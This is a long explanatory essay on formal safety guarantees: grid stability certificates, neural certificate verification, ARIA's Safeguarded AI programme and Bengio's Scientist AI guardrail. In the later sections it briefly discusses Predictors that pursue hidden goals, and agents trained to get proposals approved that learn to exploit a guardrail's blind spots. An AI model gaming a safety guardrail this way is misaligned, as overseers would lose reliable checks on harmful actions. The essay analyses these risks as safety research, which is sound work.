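On a real network, the ideal filter needs information from the entire system, because how fast the frequency changes at one battery depends on generators hundreds of kilometres away. Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese replace it with a local version for inverters, the devices that connect batteries and solar farms to the grid. Each inverter adjusts its power using only its own estimates of the frequency and of how fast it is changing. The authors prove how far the local version can deviate from the ideal one, given the filter's response time, changes in demand and measurement errors. They also work out how much further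 the frequency moves when an inverter cannot supply any more power. These results cover several of the idealisations in the battery example. The proofs apply to a simplified model of the grid, and the authors used simulations for a detailed model of a standard test network with 39 buses (the junctions where lines, generators and loads meet).

For systems with many variables, people often can't write a barrier function by hand, so they train a neural network to be one. Training adjusts the network until it satisfies the barrier conditions at a large number of sample states. The network could still violate the conditions at states between the samples, so a verifier has to check those too.

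*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes how a leading program does this. The verifier takes a box of states and computes a simple linear function that always lies below the expression it must prove positive. The lowest value of a linear function on a box is easy to find. If that value is above zero, every state in the box passes. If it isn't, the verifier cuts the box into smaller ones, where the linear function fits more tightly, and tries again. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once.

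The problem is that the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of variables. Cutting each variable's range into ten pieces gives ten boxes for the battery example but ten billion for a system with ten variables. The verifier doesn't need to cut everywhere, but the computation required still grows steeply. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) uses graphics processors to speed up a checker of this kind and still describes large networks as "a fundamental challenge". For systems with random disturbances, *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) improves on earlier methods and handles up to five dimensions. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, avoid the full search by running the checks while the system operates and covering only the states it could reach soon.

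### How far the proofs reach

Albustami and colleagues produced the most realistic grid certificate among recent results. Their model includes the generators' control equipment and the network's voltages, which most earlier work eliminated by simplifying the network. They add a safety filter, then verify the resulting system by computing a region that is certain to contain every state it could reach and checking that the region lies inside the safe limits.

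On the 39-bus network, they certified that all ten generators stay within 0.5 Hz of normal for 2.5 seconds while demand rises by 2 per cent over 0.8 seconds. The result holds even if demand differs from the forecast by up to 1 per cent. The computation took about eight minutes. The frequency never came within 0.4 Hz of the limit, so this was an easy test. They also certified voltages on a smaller network with four generators, again for a 2 per cent rise in demand.

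No certificate covers the sudden loss of a generator. In a simulation of that event on the four-generator network, the frequency left the permitted band even with the filter running, because the filter couldn't change the generators' output enough. On the 39-bus network, the ordinary controls kept the frequency within the band in simulation, and the filter didn't need to intervene. The method also doesn't scale much beyond 39 buses. In preliminary tests on a 140-bus network, the one-off preparatory calculation did not finish in any practical time.

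The battery's certificate covers the instant loss of 6 per cent of supply and holds for ever, but in a model with only one variable. The 39-bus certificate covers a smooth 2 per cent rise in demand for 2.5 seconds, in a model with well over 170 variables. None of these papers has a certificate for a large, sudden loss in a detailed model of a large grid, which is what an operator would most want.

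Albustami and colleagues had as much trouble choosing the disturbances as dealing with the size of the network. They first described the disturbance by limits on how fast demand could change, how fast that rate could change, and so on. Those limits allowed demand to reach about 4,000 times its normal level within 1.5 seconds, which no controller could cope with. So they restricted the proof to demand within 1 per cent of a forecast. The restriction is sensible, but it makes the certificate only as reliable as the forecast. Scientist AI could provide a well-calibrated estimate of how often demand strays from the forecast by more than 1 per cent.

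Larger systems become manageable if a proof can use their structure. One option is to build the certificate from parts. *Invariance is Compositional for Continuous-time Systems* (2026) considers 100 small generation units, each linked to six neighbours, and proves that every unit's voltage stays between 47.2 and 48.6 volts despite irregular changes in load. Adding another unit means checking two more inequalities, without changing the existing certificates. *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) reports a similar reduction in work for learned certificates. Its method verified a platoon of 50 vehicles in about 18 minutes, while retraining and checking everything from scratch had not finished after four hours. The gains were comparable for drone formations and small power networks.

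Another useful structure is monotonicity. A system is monotone if raising any of its variables now never lowers any of them later. On a motorway, for example, more cars on one stretch never lead to fewer cars further along. If a monotone system is safe when every variable in a box is at its highest, it is safe everywhere in the box, so the verifier needs to check only a few corners.

Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, used this to certify a network with 13,659 variables in 13 minutes on a laptop. The network has the wiring of a large European grid model, but each bus is an oscillator with a single variable, its phase, and its own control input. The model has no inertia, voltages or generator equipment, so the result does not show that the scaling problem is solved. Inertia would break the ordering in the form the proof needs. When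 a generator runs ahead of its neighbours, they slow it down, so a higher starting angle leads to a lower frequency. Alavi and colleagues point out that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, but give no example of a realistic grid treated that way.

Even in their own setting, the number of boxes needed depends heavily on the form of the certificate. For a road with two segments, a certificate with one step of lookahead needed 103,000 boxes, while one with 100 steps needed four.

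*Koopman-Corrected DeePC with Conformal Safety Certificates for Transient Frequency Control* (2026) also reports a case in which grid certificates were wrong. It describes a controller for a nine-bus network that issues certificates as it runs. Each certificate includes a safety margin based on the size of the controller's past prediction errors, and the guarantee holds only under a defined set of conditions. In one test, a fault disconnected a line in a way those conditions did not cover. The controller certified four moments as safe within about 0.06 seconds, and each time a generator then left the permitted band. The margins were about 0.1 Hz, but the prediction errors were between 0.12 and 0.25 Hz. These were the only failed certificates in the paper, and they do not contradict its theorem, which does not cover that kind of disconnection. An operator relying on the certificates would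 have needed to know that the conditions no longer applied.

### A language model that proposes certificates

None of the certificate work above uses a Scientist AI predictor, and we know of no published system that joins one to a verifier, though one may exist. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest system, in which an ordinary language model proposes certificates and other programs check them. The model receives a system's equations and the region the system must avoid, then suggests a formula for the certificate and, where needed, a control rule. A program turns the suggestion into a list of conditions and tests them on sample states, which quickly rules out bad suggestions.

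The conditions that survive go to solvers, programs that either find a counterexample or prove that none exists. If the solvers run out of time, a second agent tries to write a proof in Lean, a proof assistant whose small core program checks every step. Failures go back to the language model, which tries again.

In one example with two variables, x₁ and x₂, the model proposed 1 − x₁² − x₂², a barrier function much like the battery's. The solvers proved three of the four conditions. They could not prove the fourth, which contained a cosine, but the Lean agent proved it on its third attempt. Across 105 test problems, the system verified 81 certificates. With a single proposal and no feedback, it would have verified about 63. Only 25 of the problems have five or more variables, so the scale is still modest.

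The search for certificates doesn't seem to need Scientist AI, because a wrong certificate fails the check. But Cao and colleagues take the equations as given, and Scientist AI would be useful for judging the equations and the disturbance bound. Scientist AI could therefore assess the assumptions, while a language model searches for the certificate and a proof checker confirms it.

### Verified software and the British programme

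Formal proof has had its clearest practical success in software. The best-known case is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls what every other program can do. Its developers published a formal proof of its correctness in 2009. In a later programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), the American defence research agency DARPA put seL4 and other verified components into real vehicles and had teams of hackers attack them. The components withstood the attacks, including on a helicopter that can carry a crew.

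This treatment suits a kernel much better than a grid. People wrote the kernel's code and designed the processor it runs on, so the world model can mostly be taken from their work, and it doesn't have to include events like lightning strikes or cold evenings. But the effort needed for such proofs has scaled poorly with the size of the software, so verified kernels are still unusual.

ARIA's programme aimed to extend this kind of assurance to the physical world, so its record is useful evidence of how widely it can apply. In its call for applications, ARIA (2024) offered £5.4 million to ten teams for a first phase and planned to spend £8.4 million on a second.

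SAGEflex, an energy project at the University of Oxford, addresses a problem close to the battery example. Home batteries, electric cars and heat pumps could help to balance the grid, but there are far too many for one central computer to direct. Researchers have trained AI agents to coordinate such devices. According to the University of Oxford's *SAGEflex* page, grid operators have not adopted these agents because they lack safety guarantees, which the project aims to provide. The university cites an International Energy Agency estimate that smart flexibility could save $270 billion in network costs worldwide by 2040. These pages describe the project's aims, and two searches found no published results from it.

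The supply-chain project has reported more progress. ARIA reports that the project's team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in biopharmaceutical supply chains, built a library of mathematical models of their processes and identified the most promising uses. HASH has since worked with chemical and drug companies. Its chief executive, Dei Vilkinsons (2026), writes of extending the company's models to provide "probabilistic proofs of safety", which suggests that they don't yet do so. The project has therefore produced world models, which have to come first, but has reported no certificate for a working supply chain. ARIA's programme page names clinical trials as a goal but describes no results in that field.

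In November 2025, the programme dropped a planned £18 million grant for developing specialised AI, because ordinary frontier models were improving so fast that they would soon have the needed abilities. Dalrymple, then its director, wrote in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he now favoured a formally verified firewall as the first demonstration. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control used to have dedicated wires but now send much of their traffic over the internet, where AI is making attacks easier. Results also come faster in information technology than in physical infrastructure.

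In early 2026, ARIA cancelled the second call for cyber-physical applications and shifted the programme's demonstrations to cybersecurity. The first-phase projects were allowed to finish, and a few may get extensions. The original plan was partly to show that powerful AI could be deployed through a safe, restricted channel while the most dangerous models were kept from the public. ARIA concluded that the models were becoming openly available anyway.

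ARIA attributes the cancellation to urgency and the pace of AI and reports no technical failure, so the cancellation doesn't prove that guarantees for physical systems don't work. But the second phase would have produced the strongest evidence for such guarantees, which will now come later or from somewhere else. The change also fits the pattern in the technical results. When time was short, the programme chose the domain in which people can write down most of the world model.

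Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, set out the new plan in May 2026 in *Safeguarded AI: Programme Thesis v2.0*. The programme starts with cybersecurity and is meant to move on to richer systems as its tools mature, including controllers for energy, transport and medical devices. It also funds a broad range of theory. One of the teams ARIA lists is led by Alessandro Abate, who is also a senior author of *LLM2Cert*. The programme ends in late 2027, so the control systems may have to wait for whoever takes up the tools afterwards.

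For scientific models, such as those of epidemics, the climate or the economy, Ammann suggests that the verification target may have to shift "from correctness to consistency", because the evidence is mixed and the causes are often uncertain. A consistent model doesn't contradict itself or the other models and data it is supposed to fit with, but it may still be wrong about the world. If an epidemic model predicts more hospital patients with a disease than people who have caught it, a verifier can reject the model without knowing anything about the real epidemic.

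The same kind of check could apply to Scientist AI's forecasts. The probability that a flood will happen and overwhelm a hospital can't be higher than the probability that the flood will happen, and a simple program could catch a Predictor that broke this rule. But a Predictor can pass every such check and still give a badly wrong probability for the flood.

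## Open-world questions: predicting harm without a closed model

Suppose a grid operator proposes a winter tariff that makes electricity much more expensive between four and eight in the evening. If it works, peak demand falls and the grid needs fewer power stations on standby. A model of the grid can represent this benefit as a change in demand. But the frequency model has no variable for indoor temperature, so it cannot represent a pensioner who switches off an electric heater at four to save money. A verifier that relied on this model would pass the tariff no matter how many homes went cold.

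Engineers could add room temperature to the model, but they would then have to add insulation, income, illness, debt and whether a neighbour visits, and the list has no obvious end. Bengio told the 80,000 Hours podcast in April 2026 that it is "essentially impossible" to write harm as a formula in domains that involve humans and society. Scientist AI is supposed to avoid this problem by accepting a description of the harm in ordinary language.

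The description still has to be definitely true or false, so "The tariff is unfair" doesn't qualify. It could be "This winter, at least 50,000 more households than last winter will spend a week or longer in homes below 16 °C". The Predictor has to estimate the probability of that statement both with and without the tariff.

### From claims to a probability

In the 2026 design by Bengio and colleagues, readings from thermometers in people's homes would count as facts. The output of a heat-loss simulation would also count, but only as the fact that the program produced that number. A supplier's press release, a charity's report and a household's survey answer that it keeps warm enough would all be claims. Even a finding in a scientific journal would normally be a claim.

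For this question, claims would greatly outnumber facts. The Predictor learns from claims by trying to explain why people made them. Suppose a supplier announced that an earlier tariff had left nobody cold. The Explainer proposes statements that might account for the announcement, such as "The supplier wanted the regulator to extend the tariff". The design also requires it to include the claim itself, "The earlier tariff left nobody cold", so the Predictor has to give that a probability too. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio gives the example of people who say the Earth is flat. However many people say it, false beliefs explain their words better than a flat Earth does, because that explanation also fits everything else known about the planet.

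The Predictor can answer a question directly, or it can use the Explainer again and average over several possible situations. Suppose the Explainer proposes two independent statements for the tariff (the numbers here are invented). One is that a long cold spell will occur, which has a probability of 20 per cent with or without the tariff. The other is that many poorer households will ration their heating, which has a probability of 30 per cent with the tariff and 5 per cent without it. Each statement can be true or false, so there are four situations.

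| Situation | Probability with the tariff | Probability without it | Chance of the harm in that situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold spell and rationing | 6% | 1% | 20% |
| Rationing only | 24% | 4% | 1% |
| Cold spell only | 14% | 19% | 4% |
| Neither | 56% | 76% | Close to 0 |

Multiplying each situation's probability by its chance of harm and adding the results gives a risk of 2 per cent with the tariff and 1 per cent without it. Over half of the 2 per cent comes from the first row. An official who reads the Explainer's statements can see that the forecast depends mainly on how many people will ration their heating, and could commission a survey or a trial to find out.

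A real question would involve too many statements to list every combination, so the system draws a random sample of combinations, which adds its own error. With 100 draws from the table, the estimate of each of the two risks would typically be off by about a quarter of its value. With 10,000 draws, the typical error falls to about 2.5 per cent of the value.

The 30 per cent is a claim about cause and effect, and records of existing customers could easily mislead the Predictor about it. People who chose a peak-price tariff may well have better insulation or more flexible days than everyone else, so their homes could stay warm even if imposing the same tariff on the whole country would be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues require the Predictor to distinguish between observing something and bringing it about. But it can learn the difference here only if the data include something like a randomised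 trial, or if it correctly infers why people chose their tariffs.

### The guardrail's rule

For the tariff, the guardrail's comparison of the log-odds of harm from acting and from abstaining is:

ln(0.02/0.98) − ln(0.01/0.99) = −3.89 + 4.60 ≈ 0.70

If the designers have set the threshold at 0.5, the guardrail blocks the tariff. A negative difference counts as zero, so an action that reduces the risk always passes.

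A threshold of 0.5 lets an action multiply the odds of harm by up to about 1.65, so a risk of 1 per cent can rise to just over 1.6 per cent, and a risk of 30 per cent to 41 per cent. The threshold is therefore stricter about rare harms, which seems sensible for catastrophes but suits cold homes less well, since many people are cold every winter.

This matters when the description of the harm is vague. Suppose the designers write only "households will be dangerously cold", and the Predictor gives equal weight to two readings. The risks are 2 and 1 per cent on the strict reading, as before, and 30 and 29 per cent on a looser one. The averages are 16 and 15 per cent, so the excess is only 0.08 and the tariff passes. Bengio argued in the interview that ambiguity makes the system more cautious, because the Predictor's answers move away from 0 and 1 and the system will probably reject the request.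 That argument works for a guardrail that tests the risk itself, but the 2026 rule tests the increase in risk, and averaging in the loose reading hides the doubling on the strict one. Designers can avoid this by listing the two harms separately and running the check on each.

The rule also assumes that doing nothing is safe. Bengio and colleagues formulate it for releasing or withholding a prediction, and they note that cases where abstaining is risky need a separate analysis. The tariff is such a case. Without it, the grid might run short of power on a January evening, and a blackout would also leave homes cold. If the Predictor included blackouts and also estimated a 2 per cent risk without the tariff, the excess would be zero and the tariff would pass. If the designers had counted only cold caused by high bills, the guardrail would block the tariff without accounting for the risk of a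 blackout.

Several actions that are acceptable individually can also add up to an unacceptable risk. Three actions that each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.4 would all pass a threshold of 0.5, but together they would raise the log-odds by 1.2, which takes a 1 per cent risk to about 3.2 per cent. The paper therefore sets a second limit, called A_safe, on the increase caused by everything the system does. Bengio and colleagues suggest dividing that limit among the individual decisions, but they leave the method for later work.

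### What the theorem proves

The paper's main theorem concerns the training of the Predictor. It starts from a chosen harm and a chosen A_safe. A Predictor is dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the harm by more than A_safe, compared with a system that never answers. The theorem is:

probability that training yields a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Bengio and colleagues define the two factors by grouping all possible Predictors into bands by their loss, which measures how far a Predictor's answers are from the posterior. Training tries to reduce this loss. Before training, when the network's settings are random, some fraction of the Predictors in each band would be dangerous. R_shell is the largest of those fractions. C_bad is the most by which training can multiply the dangerous fraction within any band, at any step.

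The proof is short, and all the difficulty is in showing that R_shell and C_bad are small. Suppose R_shell is one in a billion and C_bad is 1,000. Multiplying them shows that, at any point in training, at most one in a million of the Predictors in each band is dangerous. The overall probability is an average over the bands, so it is also at most one in a million. If C_bad were a billion, the bound would be 1, which is useless.

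The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. Bengio and colleagues imagine the Predictor as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that could gradually harm 100 users over 100 critical exchanges each. To allow that harm, the Predictor would have to misjudge all 10,000 exchanges in the dangerous direction. If a random Predictor had an independent 1 per cent chance of making each mistake, the chance of making all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The theorem doesn't assume independence, and the figure is only meant to give a sense of scale.

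This argument is much weaker for the tariff. A single answer that underestimates the tariff's effect could get it approved, and the cold homes would follow without any further mistakes. If 1 per cent of the Predictors in some band make that error, R_shell is at least 0.01, and the theorem can't guarantee a risk below 1 per cent. Bengio and colleagues say they have in mind harms that a single mistaken prediction is unlikely to cause. The theorem is therefore much more reassuring about elaborate plots than about an ordinary bad policy.

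The argument for a small C_bad rests on consequence-invariance, the rule that the effects of the Predictor's answers must not influence training. Training could then favour dangerous Predictors only by accident. Formally, if two futures are equally probable and differ only by a relabelling, training must treat them alike. In the paper's example, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the published forecast influences the direction. A Predictor that respects the symmetry between up and down can't steer the number to +10 from both sides. It could still steer it to zero, because swapping up and down leaves zero unchanged. The protection this gives in a realistic setting depends on how many such symmetries there are, which the paper doesn't analyse.

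Neither factor can be computed in practice. Researchers could look for dangerous Predictors within a narrow band. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it. Drawing random networks doesn't help much, because a random network almost never predicts as well as a trained one. The theorem also assumes that training starts from random settings. The paper rules out starting from an existing language model, although it recommends experiments that start from one. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio accepted that the mathematics probably won't apply to the first rough versions.

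The paper also has a result about overconfidence. At a margin of 0.1, the Predictor fails if it gives more than 95 per cent when the posterior is below 90 per cent, or less than 5 per cent when the posterior is above 10 per cent. If the Predictor approaches the posterior as computing power grows, such failures become vanishingly rare among the questions people ask, at this margin or any smaller one. But this only describes the long run. Also, at a margin of 0.1, answering 1 per cent when the posterior is 9 per cent doesn't count as a failure, although that error would be large enough to change the decision on the tariff.

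### Why this is different from a certificate

The battery's certificate shows that, with one particular controller, the frequency stays within its limits under every pattern of shortfalls up to 1.8 GW, as long as the model is right. The Scientist AI theorem instead limits how often training runs would produce a dangerous Predictor, and nobody can use it to check whether the Predictor they have is dangerous. The bound in the 2024 oracle paper is closer to a certificate, since it limits the probability of harm from a given action.

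Even a Predictor that isn't dangerous can approve a tariff that leaves people cold. If it correctly puts the risk at 1.5 per cent, the guardrail lets the tariff through, and the harm happens in about one in 67 such cases. More importantly, the theorem measures danger using the posterior's probabilities. Suppose the data contain almost nothing about homes with prepayment meters, which cut off the supply when the credit runs out. The posterior might put the risk at 1.5 per cent when it is really 15 per cent. A Predictor that reproduced the posterior perfectly would approve the tariff and still not count as dangerous under the paper's definition.

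Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their argument covers only the possibility that the Predictor itself pursues hidden goals. It leaves out honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, and misuse of an honest Predictor, such as a supplier asking which households would pay the most before they complained. It also doesn't settle whether the posterior accounts for the relevant hazards at all. When LawZero announced the paper, it called the result a formal case that rests on assumptions and "not an absolute guarantee".

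The theorem doesn't cover attempts to fool the guardrail either. If the tariff had been designed by another AI whose training rewarded it for getting proposals approved, that AI might have learned to find proposals whose risk the guardrail underestimates. Bengio said in the interview that a guardrail can't win against a fully adversarial system, because every neural network makes errors. He proposes training the agent and the guardrail together, so that the agent never learns to exploit the guardrail's weak spots. This is planned for a later version of Scientist AI, and it wouldn't help a regulator who has to judge proposals from somebody else's system.

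### Whether judging facts carries over to informal subjects

Everything above assumes that the Predictor interprets "the home is below 16 °C" as a statement about the home. In mathematics and physics, its training data includes many statements marked as facts, so it can learn what the mark means. On most social questions, the data contains almost nothing but claims. The Predictor might therefore learn to judge truth in mathematics and physics but imitate people on social questions. Bengio made much the same point about data in the 80,000 Hours interview, saying that for what people want, or for psychology, history and society, usually "the only thing we have are communication acts", which often contradict each other.

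Bengio and colleagues respond to this objection partly by requiring the Explainer to always include the claim itself among the possible explanations. This gives the Predictor practice at judging truth in every subject where people make claims. They also expect true explanations to prevail because they are simpler. If a street is cold, that one fact can explain the residents' complaints, a doctor's letter and a rise in blanket sales. A theory that refers only to what people say needs a separate explanation for each.

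The reply is plausible, but its two main parts are listed in the paper as assumptions: that explanations in terms of facts will come to dominate with enough data, and that the Predictor will interpret statements as people intend them. Bengio and colleagues say experiments should test both. They suggest checking whether the Predictor's answers stay the same when somebody rephrases or translates a question, and whether it distinguishes "X is true" from "someone said X" in subjects where its data consists mostly of claims.

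Bengio himself has identified the meaning of these statements as a weak point. When asked at a conference in November 2025 which part of the programme was most likely to prove hard, he replied that the meaning of the unobserved statements might drift (Bengio, 2025, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*). He had arguments that it shouldn't, but he couldn't completely rule it out.

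For the tariff, the danger is that "this home is too cold" comes to mean "the people in this home would say it is too cold". The two can differ a lot, because some people are too proud to complain and others exaggerate to get help with their bills. If every record is a survey answer, both meanings may fit the data about equally well. Thermometers in a few thousand homes would distinguish them by showing which homes were cold while the residents said they were fine. So the argument probably holds best where the data include some measurements, even if most are claims, and less well for harms such as feeling humiliated by a policy, which no instrument can measure.

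The paper's design also has to assume that every future event will follow some causal mechanism already at work in the data. This is a safe assumption about heat escaping through a wall, but a less safe one about a tariff that no country has tried, because people may respond to it in ways they didn't respond to earlier price rises.

In his summary of the interview for 80,000 Hours, Wiblin reports that outside critics doubt the approach would be technically solid in practice. They also think the leading AI models are advancing so quickly, and cost so much to match, that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter. On cost, Bengio answers that the training would use the same networks and methods as today's models, and that a guardrail needs less computing power because it specialises in predicting harm. Neither side has much evidence yet, because nobody has trained a Predictor of a useful size.

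### How well today's models forecast and abstain

Researchers have measured two of the abilities that Scientist AI would need, but only in ordinary AI models, which are trained differently. The results show what is possible with current methods but can't confirm that Scientist AI would work.

The first ability is forecasting. ForecastBench is an ongoing test that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. It uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. A 70 per cent forecast for something that happens scores 0.09, and lower scores are better. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported scores of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for the superforecasters. It projected that models would catch up in late 2026.

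AI systems seem to have matched superforecasters a little early. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best, from a company called Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events. These questions often concern one-off events, so they are closer to the tariff case than questions about the next value of an economic statistic.

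The human forecasts in this comparison date from 2024, and the institute adjusts statistically for the different questions. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the AI systems keep improving while the human forecasts stay fixed. The company has a commercial interest, but the institute accepts that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

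People did better in other comparisons. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes four quarterly contests, from mid-2024 to mid-2025, between a team of the best bots and a team of professional forecasters. The bots lost all four, though in one quarter the gap was small enough to be due to chance. On a later leaderboard, the professionals still ranked above every individual bot.

For its market questions, ForecastBench also gives forecasters the current market price, which already combines the opinions of many people. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined the 527 forecasters that the benchmark had tested by August 2026 and found that, after correcting for the number of tests, none had beaten the price it was given. Nobody runs a market on whether a proposed tariff will leave homes cold, so a Predictor would have to answer that question without a market price.

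Brier scores are also a poor measure of whether forecasts are accurate enough for a guardrail. If the true risk is 2 per cent and a system forecasts 1 per cent, its expected score worsens by only 0.0001, while the gap between the best model and the superforecasters in 2025 was 200 times as large. Yet that one-point error would reduce the tariff's excess from 0.70 to zero, and the guardrail would let the tariff through. The guardrail needs one forecast for the winter with the tariff and another for the winter without it. Only one of those winters will happen, so a forecasting tournament can't test the predicted difference between them, though a randomised trial could.

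The second ability is knowing when not to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests this with factual questions in subjects such as law, health and engineering. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly. A model that answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines 30 has a rate of 10 out of 40, or 25 per cent.

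On the December 2026 leaderboard, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at its medium setting and Gemini 4 Argon at its high setting have the lowest rates, at 4 per cent each. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is next at 8 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answers the most questions correctly, 79 per cent at its maximum setting, but it is not among these three. Declining to guess therefore seems to be a separate skill from knowing a lot, and developers can train for it without the Scientist AI design.

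The benchmark also gives a net score from −100 to 100, which rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones, and the best net score has risen quickly. When the benchmark appeared in late 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero and the highest score was 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. By December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 67 on a version from which the firm had removed the questions that had become too easy.

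These questions have known answers, so a model can learn from its mistakes which subjects it is weak in. For the tariff, a Predictor would have to recognise that it has little evidence for its 1 per cent estimate, without ever having seen the right answer to a similar question. A model that declines to answer an obscure question about case law may still give a confident figure for cold homes.

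## Modelling people: the difficulty both designs share

Both designs need a model of what people will do. The grid certificate represented millions of customers with one fixed number, and the tariff forecast depended on a guess about how many of them would ration their heating. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that it is "dubious" to assume a model of human behaviour can be both interpretable and highly accurate, and they note that such a model would itself be an artificial general intelligence. If they are right, engineers may have to choose between a model that experts can audit and one that predicts people well.

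Their remedy is to model people nondeterministically, as the water-tank example did with the household. A list of possible behaviours can be short and readable, because nobody has to explain why a person chooses one option over another. Electric car charging is a good test, since each owner's charger is either on or off.

### A million car chargers

Suppose the 30 GW grid from the battery example serves a million home chargers of 7 kW each. If owners plug in independently and each charger has a 10 per cent chance of being on at a given moment, about 100,000 chargers will be on, drawing 0.7 GW. Random variation will typically change that by only 300 chargers, or about 2 MW. So the grid can be very stable even if nobody can predict what any particular owner will do.

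The problem comes when owners act together. Suppose a supplier cuts its price at midnight and 300,000 chargers switch on at once. Demand jumps by 2.1 GW, above the certificate's disturbance bound of 1.8 GW. With the battery set to 2.85 GW per Hz, the frequency falls past 49.5 Hz after about 2.6 seconds and approaches 49.42 Hz, a deviation of 0.58 Hz. This assumes the battery can keep raising its output. If it can deliver only 1.425 GW, which is all the certificate required, the deviation approaches 0.9 Hz.

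A model that allows for every possible behaviour must include the case where all million chargers start at once. The table shows how much more demanding this is than assuming that fewer will.

| Most chargers assumed to start together | Jump in demand | Battery response needed | Battery power at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250,000 | 1.75 GW | 2.75 GW per Hz | 1.375 GW |
| 300,000 | 2.1 GW | 3.45 GW per Hz | 1.725 GW |
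| 500,000 | 3.5 GW | 6.25 GW per Hz | 3.125 GW |
| 1,000,000 | 7 GW | 13.25 GW per Hz | 6.625 GW |

The existing certificate covers the first row. Covering the last row requires a battery that can supply more than a fifth of the grid's demand, to protect against something that may never happen. Even then, there is no allowance for a power station failing in the same few seconds.

The operator can therefore buy a battery large enough to guarantee safety whatever the owners do, or buy a much smaller one and rely on a prediction, for example that no more than a quarter of the owners will ever respond to a signal at once. Scientist AI could estimate how likely that prediction is to hold. But if it underestimates how many owners will respond, the guarantee for the smaller battery fails.

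Sometimes engineers can avoid the choice by restricting what people's devices do. If each charger waits for a random time of up to ten minutes before starting, a million chargers add about 12 MW of demand per second instead of 7 GW at once. Other power stations then have about two and a half minutes to respond before the shortfall could reach 1.8 GW. Britain has required a delay like this in new home chargers since 2022. Owners can override it, so the model still needs a limit on how many will do so at once, but that number is easier to bound than a million people's response to a price.

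Nondeterminism is much less useful for the winter tariff and cold homes. Any household can switch off its heating at any price, so the worst case is that every home goes cold, with or without the tariff. To compare outcomes with and without the tariff, a regulator has to predict which behaviours are likely.

### Why past behaviour can mislead

Suppose electricity has cost the same at all hours for years, and the million owners plug in when they get home, at times spread evenly over five hours. About 3,300 chargers start each minute, adding 23 MW. A model fitted to these records would give 300,000 simultaneous starts a probability of practically zero. Then the supplier introduces the midnight discount, and owners set their timers for midnight. The records were accurate, but they covered only a period when owners had no reason to wait.

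The economist Robert Lucas made this objection, now called the Lucas critique, to economic forecasting in 1976. He argued that a statistical pattern observed under one policy may not hold when the policy changes, because people take the policy into account when they decide what to do. More data from the old tariff wouldn't help, since all of it would come from people who faced the old prices.

Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that might cover a million miles without needing a human to intervene. Other drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they get used to sharing the road with them. A risk estimate based on those million miles would then be too low, even if the car itself had not changed.

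A nondeterministic model can avoid this problem if its limits come from physical facts. A million 7 kW chargers can't draw more than 7 GW, whatever their owners want. But a limit of 300,000 chargers based on past records is a prediction about people, so the Lucas critique fully applies.

Economists often respond to the critique by modelling people's aims, which should be more stable than their habits. A car owner probably wants a full battery by morning at the lowest cost, and that aim predicts the rush at midnight. But people's behaviour doesn't uniquely reveal their aims.

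Suppose a heater costs 40p an hour to run in the evening, and three households switch it off. The first values an hour of warmth at only 30p. The other two value it at £2, but the second has no credit left on its prepayment meter, and the third has misread the tariff and believes the heater costs £3 an hour. A forecast that all three will leave the heater off tomorrow is right whichever explanation the forecaster believes. But a £10 grant would change only the second household's behaviour, and a clearer bill only the third's. Whether a household is being harmed also depends on the explanation, because the first is content with a cool room.

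Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to work out what people want from what they do. Dalrymple and colleagues cite results showing that most kinds of data can't identify a unique set of preferences, even in unlimited quantities. Many of the algorithms are also very sensitive to their assumptions about how people choose. This matters for guaranteed-safe AI if engineers learn a safety specification from human behaviour, because a proof could then show that a system respects preferences nobody has.

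Scientist AI favours simple theories, but Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that simplicity alone isn't enough to pick out the right explanation of someone's behaviour. The behaviour fits the theory that the person wants certain things and is fairly good at getting them, but it also fits the theory that they want the exact opposite and always choose the worst option. The second theory is absurd, but it is almost as short to state as the first.

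However, Scientist AI would have data on more than behaviour, including what people say about their reasons, facts about the human body and perhaps the balance on the prepayment meter. That balance would settle the case of the second household. The ambiguity should shrink as the data become more varied, but it may remain where the Predictor has only a meter reading.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

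A published forecast can change behaviour just as a new price can. Suppose the Predictor forecasts the chance of a power shortage this evening, and people use less electricity when the forecast is high. The chance would be 60 per cent if the published forecast were zero, and it falls by half a percentage point for each percentage point in the forecast. If the Predictor publishes 60 per cent, the real chance drops to 30 per cent and the forecast is wrong. Only a forecast of 40 per cent stays right after publication.

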